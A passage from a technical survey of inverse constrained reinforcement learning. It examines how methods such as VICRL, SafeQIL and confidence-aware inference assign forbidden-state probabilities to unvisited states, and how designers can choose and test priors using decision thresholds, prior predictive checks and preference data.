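### What training does to unvisited states

Like the classifier methods, most neural methods alternate between improving a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and updating the constraint. Each update raises φ on steps from the demonstrations and lowers it on steps from the policy's trajectories. The two adjustments cancel on steps that appear equally often in both.

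In the six-cell room, an early policy passes through A on 42 per cent of its walks, so φ for A falls quickly. D and E seldom appear in training, and F never does. If the network were a table with a separate entry for each cell, F's entry would keep its starting value. A neural network shares weights between cells, so every adjustment for A or B also changes the output for F. Whether F's output ends up resembling A's or B's depends on how the network represents the three cells.

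Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a piecewise linear score. Along any line leading away from the data, the score eventually stops bending and changes at a constant rate.

Suppose that states lie along a line, and that the network gives odds of 9 to 1 that position 0 is permitted and 9 to 1 that position 1 is forbidden. The usual logistic output treats the network's score as the logarithm of the odds, so if the score is linear in position, the odds that a position is forbidden grow 81-fold with each step to the right. They reach 729 to 1 at position 2 and about 59,000 to 1 at position 3. At position −3, the odds are about 4.8 million to 1 that the position is permitted. A Gaussian process with a short length-scale would return to its default at both ends.

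Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches certainty in almost every direction away from the data. Other architectures extrapolate differently. The output of a network with tanh units, for instance, levels off far from the data, at a value that still depends on weights fitted to the data.

### A stated prior that misses the unvisited states

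Variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), the method that *Benchmarking Constraint Inference* proposes, has an explicit prior. It treats φ as uncertain and describes it at each state-action pair with a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean of φ is α/(α + β), and the distribution gets narrower as α + β grows. A network f with two outputs supplies the parameters:

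[α, β] = ln(1 + exp(f(s, a)))

The prior is a Beta distribution with fixed parameters α₀ and β₀, the same for every pair. It implies this default:

P(forbidden) = β₀ / (α₀ + β₀)

The paper and its appendix give no values for α₀ and β₀ and refer readers to the published code for the configuration. Setting both to 1 would give a default of 0.5, while α₀ = 9 and β₀ = 1 would give 0.1.

Training maximises the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrations minus the KL divergence between the learned distribution and the prior. To make this easier to compute, VICRL replaces the KL divergence with a sum:

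Penalty = the sum, over pairs (s, a) in the dataset, of KL(learned Beta at (s, a), prior Beta)

In the six-cell room, suppose the network is a table with one entry per cell and the prior has α₀ = 9 and β₀ = 1. If the sum covered all six cells instead of only those in the dataset, only one term in the objective would involve F. That term is smallest when F's distribution equals the prior, so the network would give F a 0.1 probability of being forbidden, which is the correct posterior probability under an independent prior.

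Because the sum leaves out F, the objective does not depend on it. If f starts at zero, α and β both start at ln 2, or about 0.69, and F keeps a probability of 0.5 whatever α₀ and β₀ are. The penalty still pulls cells B and C towards a 0.1 probability of being forbidden, although people have walked through both. The stated prior therefore affects cells that the data already settle but has no direct effect on F, the one cell where it should determine the answer.

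Liu and colleagues define the training data more broadly, as the demonstrations plus the policy's own trajectories. The sum would then include A, and occasionally D, but not F.

With shared weights, F would not stay at 0.5 either, and the distribution would return to the prior far from the data only by coincidence. If f is a ReLU network, both outputs eventually become linear along any line leading away from the data. Suppose they are 1 + t for α and 1 + 3t for β, where t is the distance past the last bend. At t = 10, the mean probability of being forbidden is 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.07. At t = 100, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the distribution is narrower even though there is no more evidence at that distance. If one output rises and the other falls, the mean approaches 0 or 1.

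In tests, VICRL's policies broke the true constraint on 0 to 59 per cent of runs, depending on the task, and less often than the maximum-entropy method VICRL extends in six of seven tasks. The paper attributes this to caution, because the agent has to satisfy every constraint sampled from the learned distribution. But the tests hardly examine the network's default for unvisited states, because all seven constraints are thresholds on one quantity, such as speed or position, and everything past the threshold is forbidden. A score that continues in a straight line past the threshold is therefore right at any distance in these tasks, but it would wrongly forbid the free floor behind a pillar.

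All the methods in the comparison used networks of the same size, with three hidden layers of 64 units. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the training objectives but gives little evidence about the assumptions that the architecture adds to every method.

The paper also describes unvisited places in two conflicting ways. Its stated goal is to find the least restrictive constraint that explains the expert's behaviour, which would leave most unvisited places permitted. Yet it says of places no expert visited that "it is reasonable to infer that these locations must be unsafe". In its grid worlds, where the learned constraint can be compared with a map, the constrained regions it learned were mostly larger than the true ones.

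### Penalising the size of the constraint

Earlier neural methods had no explicit prior, but many used a penalty to keep the constraint small. Shehryar Malik and colleagues introduced the usual version in 2021. It multiplies the values of φ along a trajectory to get φ(τ), the probability that the whole trajectory is permitted. The training objective is then, in effect:

Average log-likelihood per demonstration − δ × E[1 − φ(τ)]

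The designer chooses the weight δ. According to Liu and colleagues, the average E runs over trajectories from the policy and the demonstrations. The penalty works like a sparsity prior in that forbidding more makes the objective worse, but it counts only what the sampled trajectories cross.

In the room, suppose φ is either 0 or 1. Forbidding a cell c that no demonstration visits then raises the average log-likelihood by −ln(1 − p_c), which is close to p_c when p_c is small. If the sampled walks come from the policy as it was before c was forbidden, the penalty rises by δ × p_c. For rarely visited cells, both increases are therefore proportional to p_c, and neither depends on the number of demonstrations.

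With δ below 1, the learner would forbid A, D and E, even after a single walk. With δ between about 1.01 and 1.29, it would forbid only A, and with a larger δ it would forbid none of them. An independent sparse prior applies the same penalty to every cell, so a cell like E stays permitted until thousands of walks have missed it. For F, the gain and the penalty are exactly zero, so δ has no effect on it.

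Sampling makes the result less predictable. With A forbidden, a policy would pass through E about once in 4,000 walks, so a training run may never visit E. E's value would then come from the shared weights, as F's does. The penalty also changes during training, because a policy that has learned to avoid A no longer produces trajectories that cross A. A true prior could not depend on the learner's behaviour in this way.

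### Choosing which unvisited states to label

A network trained to tell the policy's steps from the demonstrator's also gets conflicting labels where the two overlap. Liu and colleagues say that this slows training and can lead the network to misclassify safe states. Positive-unlabelled learning avoids the conflict by treating demonstrated states as known to be permitted and all others as unlabelled. Peng and Billard use a version of this that identifies reliably forbidden states before training the classifier.

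Two-step methods of this kind generally assume that permitted states resemble the labelled ones and that forbidden states look different. This is reasonable if demonstrators sample the permitted region widely, but demonstrators with a goal choose convenient states, so a permitted cell at the end of a long detour can look very different from any they visited. In the room, A and E could both be classed as reliably forbidden, although only A has strong evidence against it. F is not among the unlabelled states if those come from the policy's trajectories, so the classifier has to extrapolate to it.

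Sheng Xu and Guiliang Liu proposed uncertainty-aware inference in 2024 to reduce the number of unfamiliar trajectories by generating more training data. Liu and colleagues describe how a generative network recombines state-action pairs into new sequences and labels each one as permitted or forbidden. The method adds permitted sequences to the demonstrations and forbidden ones to the policy's trajectories, then trains the constraint network on the enlarged dataset.

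The method measures ignorance by how much slightly different versions of the constraint network disagree. Dropout produces many such versions by switching off random selections of the network's units. If two versions give a trajectory probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 of being permitted, learning whether it is permitted would provide 0.53 bits of information about which version is right. If both give 0.5, it would provide none. Xu and Liu penalise this information gain, so training favours versions that agree.

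The versions could agree about a trajectory through F and still be wrong, because they satisfy the penalty whether they all give it a probability of 0.9 or all give it 0.1. The probability they agree on depends on the labels of similar generated trajectories, and the demonstrations can't show whether those labels are right. Generated data can usefully extend evidence about A to new routes that also cross A. But for a cell that appears in no data, it replaces an unstated prior in the constraint network with one in the generator.

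### Confidence as a default

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lets the user choose how cautious to be by setting a confidence level, such as 70 per cent. The method then tries to find a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It gives each trajectory a Beta distribution for φ(τ) and uses a low quantile instead of the mean. At 70 per cent confidence, this quantile is the value that φ(τ) exceeds with probability 0.7.

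For a trajectory with no evidence either way, a natural choice is α = β = 1, which makes every value of φ(τ) equally likely. The mean is then 0.5, but the method would use 0.3 at 70 per cent confidence and 0.1 at 90 per cent. The confidence level therefore sets the default, and the user can see and change it, unlike the weights of a network.

This works only if the network's output reflects its lack of evidence. A shared encoder compares each new trajectory with every demonstration. Each comparison returns two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractional counts of evidence that the trajectory is permitted or forbidden. Suppose that both numbers are 0.1 in every comparison for a route through F, and that the counts add up. With 150 demonstrations, the total is 15 on each side, so α and β are both 16. At 70 per cent confidence, the method then uses about 0.45 instead of 0.3. More demonstrations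 of the old task would raise this further, although none of them involves F. To prevent this, the encoder would have to learn to return almost zero for unfamiliar trajectories, and the training objective doesn't directly require it to.

With the method set to 70 per cent confidence, fewer than 30 per cent of runs broke the constraint in four of five simulated robot tasks with random disturbances. The exception was a pendulum task on which every method performed poorly. On a walking robot, raising the confidence from 30 to 90 per cent reduced both violations and reward. With confidence fixed at 80 per cent, reward rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 300.

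These results show that the control works in the right direction, but a violation rate below 30 per cent does not test whether the 70 per cent confidence is correct. The confidence is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough. A constraint that is slightly too loose might lead to a violation on every run or on none, depending on where the policy goes.

A more direct test compared each method's probabilities with the true labels of 500 simulated trajectories, half of them permitted. The confidence-aware method was better calibrated than VICRL in four of five tasks and about equal in the pendulum task. Good average calibration can hide large errors far from the demonstrations if few test trajectories go there.

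### Holding unfamiliar actions below demonstrated ones

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) object to judging a whole trajectory by multiplying φ across its steps, because one unfamiliar step can make an otherwise safe trajectory look forbidden. A forbidden trajectory can also look safe if a high reward outweighs a step the network is unsure about.

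In the maximum-entropy model with a learned φ, a trajectory's weight is exp(R(τ)) × φ(τ). A single step with φ = 0.5 halves this weight, the same effect as losing 0.69 units of reward. If a new door makes F a shortcut that earns 10 more units of reward than the known route, the policy would take the shortcut about 11,000 times as often, even though there is an even chance that F is forbidden.

The SafeQIL method learns Q-values rather than trying to recover the constraint. An action's Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. A classifier estimates whether each state belongs to the demonstrated distribution. The agent earns the task reward in states that do and a safety reward, which is zero or negative, in states that don't. An agent in an unfamiliar state can therefore still gain by returning to a familiar one.

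Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that, under their assumptions about the rewards, if the classifier gives only yes-or-no answers, no action outside the demonstrations has a higher Q-value than the nearest demonstrated ones. This is no longer guaranteed when the classifier gives probabilities, so their method, SafeQIL, adds a penalty. For each unfamiliar state that the policy visits, SafeQIL finds the closest demonstrated state and uses the value of the action taken there as a ceiling. If the ceiling is 6 and the network gives the unfamiliar action a value of 8, the penalty is (8 − 6)², or 4. There is no penalty if the value is 6 or less.

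This is a prior that unfamiliar states are worse than familiar ones, with a smoothness assumption in how the "closest" state is chosen. It is milder than forbidding unfamiliar states, since the ceiling holds only on average and the policy can still take unfamiliar actions. But it doesn't account for how attractive a state would have been to the demonstrator. SafeQIL treats A, D and E alike because all three are unfamiliar, even though there is strong evidence about A and almost none about E. The penalty also applies only to states that the policy visits during training, so it puts no ceiling on F.

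Papadopoulos and Vouros compare SafeQIL with other imitation and constraint-learning methods on benchmark tasks with increasingly complex constraints. These comparisons measure how well the policy behaves in those tasks. SafeQIL does not output a probability that a state is forbidden, so it has no explicit belief about F to check.

### Better-paying alternatives as forbidden examples

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method uses reward more directly, treating behaviour near the demonstrations as forbidden if it has a higher reward. An offline method that Guorui Quan and colleagues published in 2024 also looks for behaviour with a higher reward than the expert's, but it needs a second dataset from policies that may have broken the constraint. Collecting that data with a real robot could be dangerous.

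If we apply the method to the room and count all the routes as near one another, it would generate the route through A, which costs 4, as an improvement on the walks through cell C, which cost 5. It would then label A as forbidden but not D, E or F, because no route through them is an improvement. This fits the evidence much better than treating all unvisited cells alike.

However, the route through B also improves on the walks through cell C, so the method would label B as forbidden even though other people walked through it. The method assumes locally optimal demonstrations, and a walker who chooses C when B is open is not optimal. Even with an optimal demonstrator, the label on any particular state could be wrong, as with A and A2.

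The constraint network's output, like the function g in the Gaussian-process methods, is positive for forbidden states. The training objective uses the generated examples, terms based on the KKT conditions, and a penalty on the absolute size of the output at demonstrated states. The penalty keeps the output at those states close to zero, the value at the boundary. A state just beyond the demonstrations could then easily fall on either side of the boundary, so whether the network treats it as forbidden may depend on small differences in the network's slope.

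Zhang and colleagues report that, in simulated robot tasks, their method recovers constraints better and produces safer behaviour than existing offline methods, using less data. The generated examples stay near the demonstrations, where the learned model of the robot's movement is most reliable, so further away the network extrapolates as any other would.

### Bayesian networks and priors on functions

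One way to address a network's overconfidence is to use a Bayesian neural network, which starts with a probability distribution over weights, usually normal with a mean of zero, and updates it with the data. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that, with suitable scaling, a very wide network with random weights behaves like a Gaussian process. A distribution over weights therefore implies a prior over functions, even if nobody has worked out what that prior is.

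A weight distribution symmetric around zero gives every state a default probability of 1/2, as a zero-mean Gaussian process does. The designer could lower this to 0.1 by adding a constant to the final score. In a ReLU network, however, the random part of the score grows with distance from the origin, so the constant matters less and the probability moves back towards 1/2.

After training, uncertainty about the weights does reduce overconfidence. Agustinus Kristiadi, Matthias Hein and Philipp Hennig showed in 2020 that it keeps a ReLU classifier's confidence below certainty at any distance from the data, even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain. To see why, suppose that the score's slope away from the data is normally distributed. Far away, the score is almost certain to be very large or very negative, depending on the slope's sign. The probability that a distant state is forbidden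 therefore approaches the probability that the slope points to the forbidden side.

In the earlier example with positions on a line, if the slope's standard deviation is as large as its mean, distant states are forbidden with probability 0.84 on the right and 0.16 on the left. These probabilities are more sensible than odds of millions to one, but neither matches a chosen default of 0.1. Similarly, in a ReLU network with dropout, the probability that a distant state is forbidden approaches the share of dropout versions whose slope points to the forbidden side.

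A more direct remedy is to put the prior on the network's outputs. Shengyang Sun and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2019. The designer chooses a prior over functions, such as a Gaussian process with a suitable mean and length-scale. During training, the method compares the network's outputs with this prior at a set of measurement points, which can include points far from the data.

In VICRL, a simple version would extend the penalty to pairs outside the dataset. If F were among them, it would have a probability of 0.1 in the table from the earlier example. The designer would have to be more careful with shared weights, because VICRL's prior treats every pair separately. If 1,000 extra points lay around a real obstacle, they would count as 1,000 independent reasons to consider that area permitted, and could outweigh the evidence from ten walks. A Gaussian-process prior avoids this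 overcounting because it treats nearby values as correlated.

The choice of points then matters as much as the choice of prior. A designer can cover a floor with a fine grid, but ten values for each of the 78 numbers in the highway task would give 10^78 combinations, most of them physically impossible. In 2018, Danijar Hafner and colleagues suggested an approach that needs less computation: add noise to the training inputs and train the network to be uncertain at those noisy inputs. This sets the default near the data and relies on the network to extend it to inputs farther away.

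David Burt and colleagues showed in 2020 that the full KL divergence from a Gaussian-process prior is not a usable objective for many networks, because networks with finitely many weights can produce only a tiny fraction of the functions that the prior allows. In practice, designers have to compare the network with the prior at a finite set of points or use another measure of distance. They can still test the result by evaluating the trained network at states that were in neither the data nor the measurement points, and checking whether its outputs are close to the intended default.

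## Choosing a prior and testing what depends on it

A designer who can control the default still has to decide what it should be. Some researchers have argued for permitting whatever the demonstrations don't show to be forbidden, and others for forbidding whatever the demonstrations don't show to be permitted.

### Permitting or forbidding the unseen

Without the permissive default, the best-fitting constraint forbids everything the demonstrators did not do, which Liu and colleagues call a trivial solution. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object that this constraint forbids "all untaken rather than just unsafe behavior", so it is likely to work badly once the robot gets a new goal. If the robot can only repeat what people have already done, learning the constraint has little advantage over imitating them directly.

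This default is easiest to defend when someone already knows that the place was open. Scobee and Sastry distinguish a generic model, such as a car model that includes speeds of up to 500 kilometres an hour, from a baseline model, which describes a system at a time when people understood it well. Their experiment with human walkers used the empty floor as its baseline. A generic model gives no reason to assume that a place is open, but if a room was clear yesterday, it is reasonable to assume that most of it is still clear.

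The main weakness of the permissive default is that the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations covers only what affected the demonstrators' behavior. Forbidding A is enough to explain the ten walks in the six-cell room, but that is no evidence that F is safe. A rule that had no effect on the old task may matter most in the next one.

The case for the cautious default is that a robot that wrongly stays out loses some time and someone can correct it later, whereas one that wrongly goes in may break something nobody can repair. Lindner and colleagues take this view. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) builds on their work, treating a language model's choice of each next token (a word or part of one) as an action.

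A cautious robot loses less reward as demonstrations accumulate, but the loss can take a long time to shrink. Lindner and colleagues calculate how many demonstrations are enough if the demonstrators are optimal and have goals like the robot's. If the true safe set has at most 8 corners, 349 demonstrations keep the chance of losing any reward on a new task below 10 per cent. With 1,000 corners, the same formula gives about 92,000 demonstrations.

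Caution about unseen states also doesn't always prevent accidents. Yang and Sibai's *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* compares its method, which infers a constraint from what a controller would have done without safety rules, with one that labels states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each method then trains a filter to correct the controller's unsafe actions. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision and the percentage that reached the goal.

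| Task | Edge labelled unsafe: collisions / successes | Inferred constraint: collisions / successes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple robot avoiding a circle | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 |
| Car moving at a fixed speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 |

On the first task, the cautious method was safe but rarely reached the goal. On the car and quadrotor tasks, it usually crashed. This may be because the simple robot can stop at any time but the car can't, so forbidding most of the car's options doesn't prevent crashes.

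These results don't show which default is better, because the inferred constraint also marked open floor far from the circle as forbidden. The experts' paths stayed close to the circle, so the two methods differed mainly in how they used evidence near the demonstrations.

Both defaults confuse how likely a state is to be forbidden with how bad it would be to enter a forbidden state. A violation may be irreversible, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence that a state is allowed before entering it, but this doesn't make the state any more likely to be forbidden.

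### When the choice changes a decision

Suppose that entering a state gains G if it is permitted and loses L if it is forbidden, and that staying out gains nothing. If p is the probability that the state is forbidden, entering pays on average when:

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which means p < G / (G + L)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. If a state is independent of the others and there is no evidence about it, p equals the prior. A prior of 0.01 gives an expected gain of 0.79, so the robot should enter. Priors of 0.1 and 0.5 give expected losses of 1.1 and 9.5, so it should stay out.

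Observers with priors of 0.1 and 0.5 would therefore choose the same action here, while an observer with a prior of 0.01 would choose a different one. If the loss were 2, the threshold would be 1/3, and only the observer with a prior of 0.5 would stay out. If the loss were 2,000, all three observers would stay out.

With a loss of 20, most of the observers in the six-cell room would avoid F after the ten walks. The observer who treats cells as independent gives F a 0.10 probability of being forbidden, the one with the 0.7 link gives it 0.67, and the one who thinks wet cells may be forbidden gives it 0.96. Only the observer who expects a single small obstacle would enter F, because that observer puts the probability at 0.02.

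The threshold changes if the robot can learn from its mistake. Suppose it could use F on 100 trips, gaining 1 each time, and would notice a violation on the first trip and never return. Entering then gains 100 if F is permitted and loses 20 if it isn't, so entering is worthwhile whenever p is below 0.83. If the robot can't tell that it has broken a rule, it loses 20 on every trip and the threshold is 1/21 again. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest where a violation would end the robot's work or go unnoticed.

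Methods that build caution into training are harder to adapt to such changes. Papadopoulos and Vouros's method combines reward and safety in a single value for each action, so a user who later learns that violations are more serious would have to train the system again.

A route through several states also depends on how their statuses are related. Suppose that a route crosses ten cells, each with a 0.01 probability of being forbidden. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is forbidden is:

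1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096

If the ten cells are either all forbidden or all allowed, as they would be under a single rule about wet floors, the chance of a violation is only 0.01. With a gain of 1 for a clear route and a loss of 20 for any violation, the first observer should refuse the route and the second should take it, even though both assign the same probability to each cell being forbidden. The second observer's risk would match the first's only if the default rose from 0.01 to 0.096, so in this case dependence matters as much as a nearly tenfold change in the default.

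### Drawing constraint sets from the prior

A designer can find out what a prior assumes by drawing constraint sets from it at random, before using any demonstrations. If the draws don't look like real floors, something is wrong with the prior.

The uniform prior over constraint sets, which *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adopts from Scobee and Sastry, fails this check because it forbids half the cells on average. On a large grid where a robot can move in four directions, there is normally a route across only if about 59 per cent or more of the cells, chosen at random, are open. Most large floors drawn from this prior would therefore have no route across, although demonstrators regularly cross real floors.

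A prior that forbids each cell independently with probability 0.1 gives a more realistic amount of open floor but the wrong pattern. A forbidden cell away from the edge has four permitted neighbours with probability 0.9^4 ≈ 0.66, so about two thirds of the forbidden cells stand alone, whereas real walls and tables cover several adjacent cells. Checking only the percentage of blocked floor would miss this, so it also helps to compare the size of the largest obstacle, the number of separate obstacles and the share of routes that are clear.

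The designer can also simulate demonstrators in each drawn room. If they take detours that no person would take, the prior or the assumed β may be wrong. This version of the test, called a prior predictive check, covers the whole model.

The comparison is only as good as the real examples. A prior could look excellent when compared with office floor plans but fail in a machine hall. Nobody can plot the whole of a constraint with 78 inputs, so a designer would have to inspect slices of it, such as how the forbidden speeds change with the distance to the next car.

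### Varying the prior

Many priors would pass this check, so the designer can state a family of reasonable ones, calculate the posterior for each, and report the range. The table gives these ranges for the six-cell room, with independent priors from 0.01 to 0.5 for each cell. No walk visits A, D, E or F. The ranges for D and E assume that A is forbidden.

| Cell | After 10 walks | After 100 walks | After 1,000 walks |
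|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 to 0.996 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| D | 0.01 to 0.53 | 0.04 to 0.79 | over 0.99 |
| E | 0.01 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.56 |
| F | 0.01 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.50 |

F's range of posteriors equals its range of priors, however many walks there are. The ranges for A and D eventually narrow to almost nothing, but E's has barely begun to change after 1,000 walks.

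A range of probabilities affects a decision only if it includes the threshold. With the threshold at 0.048, every prior in the family leads to the decision to stay out of A after ten walks, even though the probabilities differ a good deal. For D, the decision still depends on the prior after 100 walks, but not after 1,000. For E and F, it depends on the prior throughout, so the designer has to defend a narrower family or find other evidence.

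Varying only the default would make some conclusions look safer than they are. The earlier observers who all gave F a default of 0.1 linked F to A differently, so after ten walks their estimates for F ranged from 0.02 to 0.67, a range that includes the threshold.

The designer chooses the family of priors and can abuse that choice, because a narrow family makes almost any answer look robust. A claim of robustness is more convincing if the designer fixes the family before seeing the results and justifies its limits.

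### Constraints shared across tasks

One way to get a better prior is to learn from other tasks with the same constraints. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. Chou and colleagues used constraints shared across tasks in 2018, and Kim and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks.

Like most neural methods, theirs alternates between improving policies and updating the constraint, but it trains one policy per task and updates a single constraint with data from all the tasks.

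They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten tasks, each with its own combination of start and goal. The robot could pass through walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the learner had to work out where the walls were. A network trained on one task predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their answers, by taking the average or the maximum, didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks roughly recovered the maze.

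The joint training probably helps because one expert's visit to a state can show that it is allowed, even when the other experts' avoidance suggests it is forbidden. If nine experts avoid a corridor because it is out of their way and the tenth walks down it, the shared network's training data includes an example showing that the corridor is open. A network trained only on one of the other nine tasks lacks that example.

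More tasks still don't fully determine the constraint. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which it can be recovered completely, up to its scale. There must be as many distinct optimal experts as state-action pairs, and the constraint must have limited the reward each expert could get. A grid with 81 cells and eight moves would need 648 experts.

They argue that complete recovery is usually unnecessary, because a robot needs to know the constraint only where its tasks give it a reason to go. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a constraint learned from enough of them will be close to safe on average for new tasks from that distribution. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover F if no task in the distribution leads there, and it no longer holds once someone gives the robot a different kind of task.

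Other tasks can also teach a learner what constraints tend to look like, even when the particular constraints differ. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) used demonstrations from earlier tasks to learn a prior that made it easier to infer the reward of a new task from a few demonstrations. A learner could do something similar for constraints by learning from 50 mapped buildings how large obstacles are and which features go with them, then using this as the prior for building 51. Joint training on one maze can't provide this knowledge because it reveals only the walls of that maze.

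### Experts and language models

If there are no earlier tasks to learn from, a designer can ask people who know the building how much of the floor is blocked, how long a typical obstacle is, and whether wet areas are always off limits.

Asking experts how easily they would change their minds is also useful, because a single percentage doesn't show this. Two experts might both say that 10 per cent of cells are forbidden, one as confident as if they had seen 10 cells and the other as if they had seen 100. If 3 of the next 5 cells turn out to be forbidden, the first expert's estimate rises to 4 in 15, or 0.27, and the second's to 13 in 105, or 0.12.

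Language models are a newer source of priors. Chen and colleagues' system for rating dangerous pairs of household objects is the most direct example. In *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), a robot stores some of a user's constraints as text. A language model rewrites the text as the robot gains experience with the user, and also judges whether a proposed action satisfies it.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) provides indirect support. Its method, Pinductor, uses a language model to write programs that describe how an environment works when the agent can observe only part of it. The method did fairly well with a few recorded trajectories, which were not enough on their own to determine the environment's rules. The paper suggests that the language model's prior knowledge supplied the missing information. However, a system that correctly guesses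 how an environment works may still be wrong about what is allowed in it, such as who may open a door.

A designer can test a language model's ratings on states whose status is known. Of the states it gives a 10 per cent chance of being forbidden, about one in ten should turn out to be forbidden. Even well-calibrated ratings don't show how states depend on each other if the model rates each one separately. If the model has no information about a site's rule on wet floors, its ratings will be wrong for every puddle, so treating them as independent would badly understate the chance of many errors at once.

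### Asking for the missing evidence

The decision arithmetic also shows that an answer about F's status is worth most when the robot's belief is close to the threshold for entering. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 20, a robot that puts the probability that F is forbidden at 0.1 stays out and gains nothing. If it could first learn F's status, it would enter whenever F was permitted and gain 0.9 on average, so the answer is worth 0.9. At a prior of 0.5, the answer is worth 0.5. At 0.01, it is worth only 0.2, because the robot would have entered anyway.

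In December 2025, Qiu and colleagues turned this idea into a method for choosing demonstrations, although their program selects them to reduce uncertainty and doesn't account for gains and losses. The program looks for a start and a goal whose efficient path would touch an uncertain point on the boundary. It searches both along the boundary and across it, since the boundary may curve either way. The table shows the percentage of sampled states classified correctly using these starts and goals and using random ones.

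| Robot and constraint | Chosen starts and goals | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first constraint | 99.96 | 97.88 |
| Wheeled robot, second constraint | 100 | 99.12 |
| Wheeled robot, third constraint | 99.56 | 94.92 |
| Quadcopter, hourglass shape | 99.19 | 94.23 |
| Point moving in three dimensions, three ellipsoids | 99.14 | 97.24 |
| Point moving in two dimensions, rectangle | 97.62 | 96.92 |

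For the quadcopter, choosing the demonstrations cut the errors to about a seventh. The rectangle had the smallest proportional improvement in the table, perhaps because many of the remaining errors came from its sharp corners, which a smooth Gaussian process fits badly wherever the demonstrations are. The program also learned the shape of a physical obstacle from demonstrations on a real robot arm, but Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy for it because the arm's seven joints make the space too large to sample properly.

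The prior influences which demonstrations such a program requests. If a long length-scale gives a narrow post between two known walls almost no probability, few of the plausible boundaries will include one, and the program is unlikely to request a demonstration there. A designer could guard against this by also requesting demonstrations where the priors in the stated family disagree most. In the room, that would mean setting a task for which the route through F is attractive.

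Some states are too dangerous or awkward to demonstrate, but a person can still say which of two trajectories is better. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, infer constraints from trajectories that a person has sorted into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Their model subtracts a penalty from a trajectory's reward for each constraint violation. The further one trajectory's total exceeds another's, the more likely the person is to prefer it.

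A supervisor's choice between drawings of two routes can provide evidence about F even if nobody walks through it. Suppose the route through F costs 4 units less, but the supervisor prefers the other. If F is permitted, the model gives this choice a probability of 1/(1 + exp(4)), or 0.018. If F is forbidden with a penalty of 10, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−6)), or 0.998. The Bayes factor is about 55, so this one answer raises the probability that F is forbidden from 0.10 to 0.86. If the prior treats F as independent of other states, more walks to the old goal would not change that probability at all.

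Papadimitriou and Brown tested their method on two simulated running robots that had to stay behind a line, at position 8 for one and 10 for the other. Their estimates were typically off by about 0.3 and 0.4. An earlier method that learned from demonstrations alone was off by about 8.4 and 10.2, because it tended to put the line close to where the robots started. It also took about six hours, while theirs took less than one. The comparison mainly shows the value of different data, since their method had 100 trajectories labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while the earlier one had 200 supposedly good ones, some of which broke the rule.

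Rankings can also show how serious a violation is, which can't be learned from demonstrations that never break a rule. In one simulation, the penalty was 10 for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. The method estimated these penalties more accurately when the person also said roughly how much worse one group of trajectories was than another. With a gain of 1, the penalties give thresholds of 9 per cent and 1 per cent, so a robot that thinks a state has a 5 per cent chance of being forbidden should enter if the penalty would be 10 and stay out if it would be 100.

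However, rankings provide no information about a feature that appears in none of the ranked trajectories. Papadimitriou and Brown's sampler compares candidates by their likelihood alone, which amounts to a flat prior. Changing the penalty on such a feature doesn't change the likelihood, so the sampler would accept every proposed change and the penalty would drift without limit. To get a meaningful estimate for that feature, a designer would have to add a proper prior or show the supervisor a trajectory that includes it.
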